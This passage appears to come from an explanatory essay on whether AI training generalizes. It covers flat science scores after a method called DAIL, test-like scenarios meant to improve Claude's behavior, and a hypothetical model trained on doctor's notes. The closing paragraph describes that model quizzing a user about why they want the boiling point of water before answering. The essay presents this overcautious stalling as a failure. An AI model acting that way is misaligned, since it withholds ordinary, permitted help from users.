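The science scores after DAIL are a more precise but less favorable null result. Careful mathematical reasoning could plausibly help with physics, so a flat score means the training did no harm but little of it transferred. Anthropic's test-like scenarios are a clearer failure, because they were meant to improve Claude's behavior in general and the wider assessment found little improvement.

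Developers would need to test the model trained on the doctor's notes both on questions where it should ask for more information and on questions where it should answer directly. If it doesn't ask the tenant about the lease, the principle has failed to carry over. A model that asks why someone wants to know the boiling point of water before answering has learned the doctor's habit without learning when to use it.
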